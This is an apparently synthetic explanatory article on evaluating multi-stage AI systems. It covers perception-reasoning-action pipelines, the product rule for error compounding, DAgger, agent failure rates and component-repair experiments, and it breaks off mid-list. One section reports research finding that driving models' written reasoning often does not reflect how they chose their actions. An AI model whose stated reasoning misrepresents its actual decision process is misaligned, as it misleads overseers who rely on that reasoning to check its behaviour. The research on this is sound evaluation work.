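# Component-level and system-level assessment of AI pipelines: perception, reasoning and action

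## Components, whole systems and the loop of perception, reasoning and action

Component-level assessment and system-level assessment are two ways of evaluating an AI system that has several parts. Component-level assessment scores one part on its own output, such as how many objects a detector finds or how often a planner picks a usable route. System-level assessment scores what the whole system achieves on its task. The distinction matters most for systems that take in information from their surroundings, work out what to do and then act, such as self-driving cars, robots and AI agents that operate a computer. The two kinds of score can lead to different conclusions about which of two systems is better and what an engineer should repair.

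### A warehouse robot

A parcel warehouse might use a robot that reads the label on a parcel, chooses a shelf and places the parcel there. The robot's software has three components, meaning parts with their own input and output. A label reader turns a camera image into an address, a shelf chooser turns the address into a shelf number, and an arm controller turns the shelf number into movements. In this robot, they perform the perception, reasoning and action stages respectively. A stage is a function, whether or not a separate component performs it. Another robot might have two label readers, or one large model that turns images directly into arm movements.

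If the robot photographs the label once and then acts without looking again, its software forms a one-way pipeline, in which information passes from each component to the next and never back. If the label reader misreads the address, the shelf chooser may choose the correct shelf for the wrong address. This is a carried-over error, an error in a stage's output that comes from a faulty input. In a loop, the robot looks again after it acts. If the parcel has slipped, the next image shows it on the floor and the robot can pick it up. Loops also let a system's mistakes alter its later inputs. For example, if the robot drops a parcel and it lands label-side down, the label reader can't read the address.

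An engineer can run the label reader on 1,000 stored photographs and count the correct addresses, but the warehouse manager would rather know how many of the day's parcels reached the right shelf. Neither number determines the other, partly because a robot with three stages that are each right 95% of the time will not have the same accuracy overall.

Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded inputs that its outputs cannot change, while in a closed-loop test its actions change what it receives next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the robotaxi company, compares open-loop testing to "stepping into a video replay", where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. Evaluators can run either kind of test on a component or a whole system. They can test the entire robot in open loop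 by playing it a recorded shift and comparing its proposed movements with a human worker's. They can also test the arm controller alone in closed loop by putting it on a bench with a real parcel and a shelf number.

### Where the three stages come from

The division into perception, reasoning and action comes from robotics. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) reports that the dominant view in AI in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot's control system should consist of a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. The sensing system turned raw sonar or camera data into a model of the world. The planner used that model and a goal to produce a plan, which the execution system carried out. Information flowed one way, from sensors to motors. Researchers put nearly all their effort into world models and planning, because they thought execution was easy.

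This design, known as sense-plan-act, had trouble outside tidy surroundings. Planning took time, so the world could change before the plan was ready. And when one step had an unexpected result, the robot carried out the remaining steps even though they no longer suited the situation. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the researcher who has to chase the robot and hit its emergency stop button. A test of the planner alone would have missed both problems, since the plan could be perfectly good for the world model the planner received.

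In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1985) divided the traditional design into five slices: sensing, mapping, planning, task execution and motor control. Information enters the robot from the environment and returns through action, so the loop closes through the environment. Brooks also noted that an engineer who improves one slice must either keep its interfaces to the neighbouring slices fixed or change those slices too, a constraint that still affects component tests.

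His own design divided the robot by behaviour. The lowest layer avoided objects, the next wandered, and the one above that explored. A builder could debug the bottom layer as a complete working robot before adding the others. Such a robot has no single perception component for an evaluator to score. But the layers still depended on each other. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that even small changes to low-level behaviours meant redesigning the whole controller. Dividing a system differently seems to change which parts an evaluator can test alone without removing the dependence between them.

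Several fields use versions of the three stages under different names. The classical chain in driving software has four modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. The software detects objects, forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, plans a trajectory and converts it into steering, throttle and braking. Prediction does not fit neatly into either perception or reasoning. For agents that operate screens, drive or control robots, *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Perceptor that condenses the environment into a "snapshot", a Planner that queries a language model for the next plan and an Executor that turns the plan into actions. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Multimodal models that only answer questions about images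 have no action stage beyond the answer itself, so their evaluators tend to sort errors into perception and reasoning.

### Built-in and imposed divisions

Li and colleagues kept only agents whose code contained all the core components, so the division they used was already in the software. An evaluator can also apply it to a system without such parts. For example, a single neural network could replace the warehouse robot's three programs, turning camera images into arm movements. Someone reviewing the day's failures might still say that the robot misread a label, but the network doesn't output an address that they could check. The stages are then the evaluator's description, and the network may not do anything that corresponds to them.

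Many driving systems fall between these two cases. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers intermediate architectures, including ones that engineers train as a whole but give auxiliary outputs that people can inspect. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the term "end-to-end" as overloaded, because the systems with that label keep internal structure and only couple their parts around the final driving behaviour.

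Waymo's design is one of these hybrids. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers train end to end and whose parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers without a fixed human meaning. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road, partly so that other software can validate its decisions. Engineers can score these outputs as they would a separate detector's, but a correct list of objects does not prove that the planned trajectory depends on it, because the part that generates trajectories also receives the embeddings. Waymo warns of "black box failures" in purely end-to-end driving, but it is describing its own product and publishes no comparison of designs alongside the warning.

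Some models produce text that looks like a substitute for the missing intermediate output. Vision-language-action models, which take in images and put out both text and movements, often write a line of reasoning before they act, for instance that they will slow down for a pedestrian. Scoring that text as the reasoning stage assumes that the action depends on it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same and edited the model's reasoning by reversing the decision, negating it or inserting a decision from another scene. Then they measured how much more the planned trajectory moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they also measured the shift when they blanked the cameras.

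In Alpamayo-1.5, the model most consistently sensitive to content, editing the text's content moved the trajectory 14% to 19% as much as blanking the camera input did. In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had, on average, nearly five times the effect of changing its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models moved left or right when their text said they would. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155, which is about chance level. The Alpamayo figure may overstate the mismatch, because some of its statements describe small nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a bending road can still end up to the right. AutoVLA's movements matched its text very well but hardly depended on what the text meant, so text and trajectory can evidently agree because both derive from the same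 input.

Two other studies of driving models offer similar evidence. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own state and its navigation lowered them sharply. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose its action. In its test on 200 samples, further training often improved the trajectory even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. An evaluator can check whether the written reasoning fits the image and whether the movement fits the reasoning. These checks can expose unfaithful reasoning, but they can't confirm that reasoning is faithful, because the model could write a consistent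 account and compute the action in another way.

### Errors that fit two stages

Suppose nearly all parcels from one sender go to Leeds, and the robot reads "Leeds" on a parcel for Leicester. This would be a perception error if the label reader never registered the letters, but it looks more like bad reasoning if the reader registered them and the sender's usual destination outweighed them.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make errors of this sort. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied ten of them on altered images such as a blue banana, which a model may call yellow. Simple classifiers could recover the altered attribute from the models' early internal activity almost equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The margin by which the image-based option outweighed the expected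 one at the final layer predicted the answer. The researchers conclude that the models' perception is good enough and that the errors arise in arbitrating between visual evidence and expectation.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, complicate that conclusion. In their example, a model reports a parrot on a pirate's shoulder where the picture shows an eagle. Across eleven models, blurring the image made answers based on expectation more common, whether the expectation was weak or strong, so the quality of the visual evidence also matters. However, image clarity and strength of expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in held-out test cases, and sharpening the unexpected object in an already clear image did not help. A warehouse with this fault and good photographs would probably waste money on a better camera, even if its engineers had classified the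 problem as a perception fault.

One solution is to add a category between perception and logic errors. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) sorts wrong answers into perception errors, logic errors and "language dominance" errors, in which a model perceives the evidence correctly but its language priors override it. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed each label from the image, the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and people then reviewed it. The labellers had only these materials, so they could distinguish evidence the model overrode from evidence it missed only by what its response mentioned. The doubts about written reasoning therefore apply to these labels too.

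A click on the wrong button is similarly hard to classify as an error of perception or action. A screen-operating agent has to find the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. Researchers call this grounding, and it can be seen as the end of perception or the beginning of action. Under the scheme of Li and colleagues, a wrong click could be attributed to the Perceptor if it had mislabelled the buttons, to the Planner if the plan named an action that the snapshot ruled out, or to the Executor if the click departed from a correct plan or the page had changed since the snapshot.

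When two of the researchers independently labelled the same 11% of the bug reports, their agreement was 0.42 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.84 on the remaining reports. Both figures cover the entire labelling scheme, including causes and visible symptoms. They show that people can learn to apply the scheme consistently, but not that it classifies each error correctly.

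Evaluators use different rules to attribute failures to stages. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, groups perception and reasoning as "Mind", separate from "Act", and assigns each failed run to the earliest stage that explains the outcome. It counts choosing the wrong object to grasp as a reasoning error. Another evaluator could attribute the same mistake to perception, and the two would then identify different weaknesses in the same robot.

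### The case for each level

Component tests appeal to engineers for practical reasons. Running the label reader on its 1,000 photographs takes few resources, the conditions stay the same between versions, and a drop in the score points to the label reader as the source of the problem. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* credits modular driving software with the same advantages, because it is simpler to debug and engineers can improve or replace its parts one at a time.

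Component tests miss failures that arise between components. *DeepInsight* (2026) reports a case study of a robot whose tasks included greeting a user and navigating to a vehicle. Of its 38 failures, 11 arose at hand-offs, for example because one subsystem finished in a state from which the next could not start, compared with 7 from the robot's high-level reasoning. The sample is small and comes from one robot, but no benchmark of the separate subsystems would have caught those 11. Component scores can also lead engineers to optimize for the wrong goal. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that they may tune perception modules for detection scores that are only weakly related to planning.

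System tests measure what users get, such as whether a parcel arrives rather than how accurately its label was read. However, a failed run doesn't identify the cause. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) recommends assessing both individual steps and the whole run, because step scores pinpoint faults but miss inefficiencies of the whole, while whole-run assessment shows system-wide patterns but gives little help in locating their source.

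In *Position*, a June 2026 paper on coding benchmarks, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues argue that end-to-end scores tell builders of coding agents too little about individual components. A coding agent is a language model with tools, instructions, background material and automatic checks around it, but benchmarks usually return a single pass rate for all of these together. One task can take hours and yields very little information. When it fails, the builders may have to remove or swap parts and run everything again to find out why. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the software around it.

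Gorinova and colleagues propose a remedy from ordinary programming, where unit tests check individual pieces of a program and integration tests check the pieces together. Integration tests come closer to real use but do not identify the broken piece, so programmers write both. Gorinova and colleagues accept the objection that end-to-end scores reflect real usage, and oppose only using those scores alone and crediting the result to the model. To the objection that separate evaluations require too many resources, they reply that misattributing improvements wastes more, and that reporting even one component score beside the overall score would help.

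That reply is plausible, but the paper gives no example of a team that improved its agent faster with component scores than without. All six authors work at Tessl, a company that has published its own evaluation methods for coding agents. The analogy with unit tests is also weaker than it looks. A programmer can normally write down what a function should return, but the right output is much less clear for the part of an agent that selects background material or splits a job into tasks. Gorinova and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that the hardest open problem in their programme is how to state in measurable terms what a system should do without prescribing how it should do it.

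## Why stage scores do not fix the score of the whole

### The product rule

Suppose the warehouse robot's label reader gets 95% of addresses right, its shelf chooser picks the right shelf for 90% of addresses and its arm controller completes 98% of placements. The simplest way to predict what share of parcels will reach the right shelf is to multiply the three rates, which gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.838, or 83.8%. This product rule assumes that a parcel reaches the right shelf only if all three stages are right. It also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one stage does not change the chance of an error in another.

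The result is lower than the weakest stage's score, and repetition widens the gap. If a job consists of 20 parcels and one misplaced parcel makes the whole job fail, the robot completes only about 3% of its jobs (0.838 multiplied by itself 20 times). Raising the shelf chooser's score from 90% to 95% would nearly triple the completion rate, to just under 9%.

Now suppose the robot notices and repairs 80% of its failed rounds. The failure rate per parcel drops from 16.2% to 3.2%, and the robot completes about 52% of its jobs, although no stage score has changed. Without repair, it would complete only 24% even with a perfect shelf chooser. A good check at the end of each round therefore helps more here than perfecting the shelf chooser, which an engineer comparing the three component scores would see as the obvious thing to fix.

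*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that repaired errors well enough to complete over a million steps without a mistake. The task was a 20-disk puzzle, with a language model performing each step. If errors were independent, a system would need to fail on fewer than one step in a million to have even a 50% chance of finishing without one. The researchers generated at least three answers to each step and chose between them by vote, adding rounds when a step remained undecided. Voting works best when wrong answers are scattered. A few steps needed many more rounds than the rest, and the researchers treated such correlated errors as a separate problem.

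The chance that all three stages are right always equals the product of three rates: the reader's success rate, the chooser's success rate on parcels whose labels the reader got right, and the arm's success rate on parcels that the other two handled correctly. But these are rates in the running robot. A test on 1,000 stored photographs or a bench with hand-picked parcels can give different rates, in which case multiplying the component scores gives the wrong number.

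### Overlapping, harmless and costly errors

If two stages are each right on 90% of cases, both are right on between 80% and 90% of cases. If crumpled parcels are both hard to read and hard to grip, the two stages may fail on the same 10% of parcels, and the other 90% go through. If the reader fails only on small parcels and the gripper only on large ones, their errors never coincide and 20% of parcels go wrong. If the errors are independent, both stages are right on 81% of parcels, close to the bottom of the range. For the three-stage robot the range is 83% to 90%, so its 83.8% is also near the bottom.

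Errors can cluster across rounds too. The robot could place 99% of parcels correctly on well-lit shifts and 68.6% on equally common dim shifts, which would still average 83.8%. It would then complete 82% of its 20-parcel jobs in good light and almost none in dim light, for an average of 41% instead of the 3% expected if every parcel had the same independent 83.8% chance.

AI agents show a similar pattern. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has run agents several times on each of many tasks, mostly in software. Nguyen and Fithian analysed those records and found that in 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed (cited in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. Some tasks are evidently much harder for a given agent than others, which can't be seen from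 an average success rate.

The product rule also assumes that any stage error makes the whole task fail. If one shelf serves a whole street, a parcel with a misread house number still reaches the right shelf. If half of the label reader's errors are of this kind, the robot's success rate rises from 83.8% to 86%. Two label readers with the same 95% accuracy could produce different results if one mostly misreads house numbers and the other misreads towns. A count of misplaced parcels also leaves out other harms, such as an injury when the arm drops a parcel on a worker.

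*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a small number of key tokens (words or parts of words) carry most of the risk of error in a language model's text. It is responding to an old argument that if a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, only 37% of 100-token texts will be free of errors, and that share will fall towards zero as texts get longer. Yet models write coherent texts of several pages. If ten of the 100 tokens had a 1% error rate and the others almost none, about 90% of the texts would be correct. The explanation is reasonable, but the paper allows the number of key tokens to grow with length in several ways or to stop growing, so it can fit many different rates of decline in accuracy as texts get longer.

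Finally, an upgrade can raise a component's own score and lower the score of something downstream. Such self-defeating improvements are exceptions to the product rule, which implies that a better stage can never make the whole worse.

### Errors that change what comes next

The classic analysis of mistakes that alter a system's later inputs concerns imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The program may choose the same action as the expert 99% of the time in recordings of the expert at work. But once the program is in control, one mistake can put it in a situation the recordings don't cover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

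If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations the expert encounters, the task has T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then the policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the chance that the policy ever leaves the expert's path is at most Tε, and once it has left, it can keep making mistakes for up to T steps.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, errors without after-effects would add up to one mistake per run. The bound is 100, so every step could go wrong. This can happen with a policy that always errs in the expert's first situation and would never err in the other 99, which gives it an error rate of exactly 1% on the expert's recordings. When it acts for itself, it errs on the first step and may never see a familiar situation again.

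This is a worst case. If the 1% risk were spread evenly over the run and one error ruined everything after it, the policy would get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite another example, in which a program predicts a sequence and each output becomes the next input. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes. In many real tasks, an error does even less harm. When a car drifts ten centimetres from the middle of its lane, its view of the road is still much like the one in the recordings, and it can steer back.

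Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy first learns from recordings of the expert. Then it acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them and repeats the cycle, so the policy learns what to do after its own mistakes.

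The bound then becomes uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover at a cost of three steps, the main term for a 1% error rate and 100 steps is 3 rather than 100. If a single error is irrecoverable, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Also, ε is now the error rate in situations that arise while the learner is acting, which may be harder than the expert's, so it need not stay at 1%.

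A weakness of DAgger is that it counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's actions become very easy to imitate, so a policy could agree with the expert on nearly every step by driving off at the start. Their later method accounts for how bad the consequences of each action are.

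A policy has at least two error rates, one on recorded situations and one on the situations its own actions lead to. An open-loop test measures the first, which is one reason open-loop and closed-loop driving scores can disagree.

Recent evidence suggests that the second rate matters for language models. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small coding agents with a larger model as the teacher. In their version of DAgger, control switched at random between student and teacher within a run, and the teacher's share shrank over time. The teacher provided the correct action at every turn. They tested the agents on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the tasks after this training and 22.9% after imitating only the teacher's runs. A student with 8 billion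 parameters solved 29.8% and 23.4%, respectively.

The researchers also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With pure imitation, the divergence fell and then rose during training, while with DAgger it stayed low. The theory predicts this, but the student's exposure to its own mistakes may not explain the whole gain. When another method trained the smaller student entirely on its own runs, the student solved 23.4%, barely better than with imitation. The teacher's interventions probably contributed by helping early runs make progress.

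### Does the failure rate stay constant?

AI agents now take on tasks of hundreds of steps, and a single failure rate would be a convenient summary of their reliability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rated agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that a very simple model fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The rationale is again the product rule, because a long task may be a chain of small ones, and failing any of them can end the attempt.

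*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the number of steps a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A step-level test would show a gain of less than one percentage point, while the system could handle tasks ten times as long.

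METR's data soon raised doubts about the constant failure rate. Under Ord's model, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve with a shape parameter, where 1 means a constant failure rate and lower values mean that the rate falls as the task proceeds. The parameter was below 1 for all the AI models, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and the failure rate falls even faster for humans.

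Another explanation, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to the 2025 paper, is that tasks differ in difficulty and the hard ones fail early. The robot with good and dim shifts completes 41% of its 20-parcel jobs and 33% of its 40-parcel jobs. Its failure rate never changes within a shift. The second 20 parcels seem far safer than the first only because nearly all the jobs that get that far take place in good light.

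Zhao proves that curves of success against task length cannot establish whether the failure rate falls within a task, because a curve that seems to show a falling rate is also compatible with rates that stay constant or rise within every task. Repeated runs of the same tasks provide some of the missing information, because they show how much the tasks differ. In Zhao's reanalysis of METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate in the main analyses, and several of the strongest models showed signs of a rising one.

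That reanalysis depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each calculation uses the previous result. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 problems eight times in each of two versions, one with 24 steps and one with the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but in 573 of 800 long runs. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop when the length went from 48 to 96 steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The score for a fixed set of steps can therefore depend on what the evaluator asks for after them.

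Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best in the experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The models also did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so testing the two operations separately would have overestimated performance on the task.

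To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect up to that point, but they too got worse when errors were inserted. This resembles the problem Ross and Bagnell described, with the model's own text as the unfamiliar situation.

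Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. In a version of the test where models had to add many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. Majority voting helped only slightly there, perhaps because the votes came after a whole chain of steps, whereas the million-step system voted on every step.

But reasoning does not guarantee a constant error rate. Both of Zhao's models reason before they answer, and for at least some problems failures accumulated faster in the second half of a run than in the first. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct intermediate result and posed the second half as a new task, the model's error rate returned to its level on short tasks.

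A constant error rate is still a useful first guess for estimating task success from step accuracy. The controlled experiments give good reasons to expect the rate to rise in long chains without correction, but they use artificial arithmetic, where an agent gets no error messages or test results that could help it recover. It is still unclear whether the rate rises or falls in real software tasks.

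### What one overall score can reveal about the stages

Inferring the stage scores from the overall score is no easier than predicting the overall score from the stage scores. Under the product rule, a two-stage pipeline's overall score of 81% could come from stages at 90% each, a perfect reader and a chooser at 81%, or a reader at 81% and a perfect chooser.

Guo (2026) proves in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, that this is not specific to multiplication. Guo describes a system of k stages by k quality values between 0 and 1. If there are two or more stages, no overall score that depends continuously on these values, so that small changes in quality never make it jump, can always identify the quality of each stage. To see why, imagine improving both stages from useless to perfect, either the reader first or the chooser first. Along both routes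 the score passes through every value between the same start and end, so different combinations of reader and chooser must share the same score.

Guo adds that when a system's score never falls as a stage improves, the combinations of stage qualities that share an intermediate score typically form a curve for two stages, a surface for three, and so on. Determining the quality of each of k stages takes at least k separate scores.

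The theorem allows exceptions at the extremes. Under the product rule, a perfect overall score means that every stage is perfect, because no other combination of stage scores multiplies to 1. Similarly, a system that scores 97% cannot have a stage below 97%. These inferences depend on the product rule and fail if later stages repair errors. For example, the warehouse could deliver every parcel correctly with a poor label reader if the shelf chooser corrected all of the reader's mistakes.

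Guo also claims that k suitably independent scores are enough, but the proof covers only small differences between systems. Two very different systems could share all k scores, just as points on different floors of a spiral car park ramp can share a position on a map, although nearby points cannot. Measuring each stage's quality directly avoids this problem, if the evaluator has access to the stages.

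Guo tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. On 500 questions, Guo degraded the retrieval by replacing the top document, the generation by using a weaker model, or both. The RAGAS faithfulness score, which is meant to assess the generated answer, fell from 0.88 for the intact system to 0.74 with the weaker model and to 0.71 with the worse documents. An engineer who saw either of the lower scores could hardly tell which half of the system was at fault. ARES context relevance did single out retrieval, falling from 0.92 to 0.59 with the worse documents but only to 0.89 with the weaker model.

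Guo then asked practitioners to diagnose a system with two planted faults: outdated documents and answers that departed from their sources. Both faults were identified by 9 of the 11 people given stage-specific scores, compared with 3 of 11 in a separate group given RAGAS scores and 4 of 10 in a third group given no scores. The groups are too small to show that RAGAS scores were worse than no scores, but the advantage of stage-specific scores is unlikely to be due to chance. In an earlier test, 24 people saw the RAGAS scores first and the stage-specific scores second. With only the RAGAS scores, 12.5% made the correct diagnosis and three quarters proposed fixing the generator first. With the stage-specific scores, 87.5% were correct, though practice may have contributed.

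## Experiments that change one component and rerun the system

Because component scores and system scores can't be derived from each other, engineers sometimes change one component, rerun the whole system on the same inputs and compare the results. In the warehouse, a worker could type in the correct address for each of 1,000 parcels while the shelf chooser and the arm controller run as usual. The typed addresses are an oracle, a perfect or human-corrected output that replaces a component's own. If the robot's success rate rises from 84% to 88%, the label reader's mistakes were causing about four failures in every hundred parcels. Engineers couldn't have worked this out from the label reader's 5% error rate, because not every misreading causes a failure.

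Repairing a component in this way measures how much its errors reduce the system's performance. Engineers can also upgrade a component to see whether the new version helps, or swap components between a strong system and a weak one to find which component explains the difference in performance. Damaging a component on purpose shows which errors the rest of the system tolerates.

### Repairing an image captioner

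Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied the repair method to a three-component system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what it recognises in the image, with a score for each word. A language model, which never receives the image, writes the 500 most likely captions from those words. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one.

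Crowdworkers corrected the components' outputs for 1,000 photographs. They added or removed words in the detector's list, deleted the language model's clumsy or nonsensical captions, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components and asked crowdworkers to rate the final caption.

Without corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector raised the figure to 68.0%, correcting the language model to 59.3% and correcting the reranker to 73.6%. All three corrections together raised it to 86.9%. Correcting the reranker added 5.6 points more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best component to improve.

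Each figure, however, depends on the component's place in the pipeline and the corrections workers could make. The reranker had an advantage because it comes last, so the caption workers chose from its top ten became the system's output. With the language model, workers could only delete bad captions, not write better ones, so its gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence of what a more capable language model would achieve.

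Some corrections made captions worse. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed that word, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses. When the detector's verbs were corrected, the language model could not always build a sensible sentence around the right verb, and it produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". With only the verbs corrected, 57.1% of captions across all 1,000 photographs were satisfactory, slightly fewer than with the uncorrected system. That small drop could be due to chance, but the examples show how a correction can make a caption worse. A later component may work well with the errors it usually receives but badly with a correct input that it rarely receives.

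The three corrections raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points when made separately, a total of 27.5, and by 29.1 points when made together. A joint gain above the sum does not necessarily mean that the components are entangled. The product rule, which assumes that each correction multiplies the success rate by the same factor regardless of the others, also predicts one. It predicts 88.8% satisfactory captions with all three corrections, while simple addition predicts 85.3%. The actual figure, 86.9%, lies between the two. With 1,000 photographs, chance alone can move such percentages by a point or two.

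A near match between the sum and the joint gain can also hide large effects that offset each other. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no good caption in the reranker's top ten, so a perfect reranker alone could satisfy them on at most 80.8%. The full set of corrections exceeded that limit because corrected word lists led to new captions for the reranker to choose from. This makes the joint gain larger than the sum. But either a better word list or a better choice among the existing captions could probably fix some of the bad captions, and the sum counts each of those improvements twice.

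### Dividing a joint gain

How much of the 29.1 points each component contributed depends on the order of the repairs. The reranker's share is 15.8 points if it is repaired first, and whatever remains of the 29.1 after the other two repairs if it is repaired last. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, averages each component's contribution over all possible orders.

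Three components can be repaired in six orders. The reranker comes first in two of them, second, after the detector, in one, second, after the language model, in one, and last in two. Its Shapley value is therefore one third of its gain when repaired alone, plus one sixth of its gain after the detector's repair, plus one sixth of its gain after the language model's repair, plus one third of its gain after both repairs. The three components' Shapley values always add up to the gain from repairing all three.

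The calculation requires results for every pair of repairs, but Nushi and colleagues report only single repairs and all three together. The table shows the shares under two assumptions about the pairs. In the first, repairing two components gains the sum of their individual gains, and the extra 1.6 points appear only when all three are repaired. The second is the same, except that repairing the detector and reranker together gains 20 points instead of 26, because the two repairs fix many of the same captions.

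| Repaired component | Gain alone | Shapley share if pairs add up | Shapley share if detector and reranker overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10.2 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Language model | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Reranker | 15.8 | 16.3 | 15.3 |

The ranking stays the same, but the language model's share doubles because of the result for a pair of repairs that doesn't include it. If the other two repairs overlap so much and all three together still gain 29.1 points, repairing the language model must add a lot once the other two repairs are in place.

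Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit than to choosing the next repair. An engineer with money for one repair needs to know how much it would improve the current system, but a Shapley value averages over all possible orders of repair, including some that may never happen. The number of runs also doubles with each added component, from 8 for three components to 1,024 for ten. The crowdwork for the full set of captioner corrections cost up to $1,850, so testing every combination by hand would soon become impractical.

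### Upgrades that make the system worse

Real upgrades are imperfect, and they can fail in ways that an oracle doesn't reveal. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement more strictly than as an upgrade that happens to hurt something downstream. It occurs when engineers replace a model with one that does at least as well on its own test, and at least one downstream model gets worse even after they retrain the downstream models on the new inputs. (The formula printed in the paper, read literally, describes a downstream model that does not get worse, so the definition in words is the one to use.)

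When correcting one component doesn't improve the system, the most obvious explanation is that a later component was trained on uncorrected output. Retraining the later component rules this out. Nushi and colleagues corrected the detector without retraining the language model, so the teddy bear caption might have improved if the language model had learned from corrected word lists. Wu and colleagues show that retraining doesn't always help.

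They split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts, which can be written with four levels of expected loss:

- L₀ is the lowest loss that any model could achieve on the downstream task.
- L₁ is the lowest loss possible for a downstream model that has to use the actual upstream model's output.
- L₂ is the lowest loss possible for a downstream model of the type the engineers have chosen.
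- L₃ is the loss of the downstream model they actually trained.

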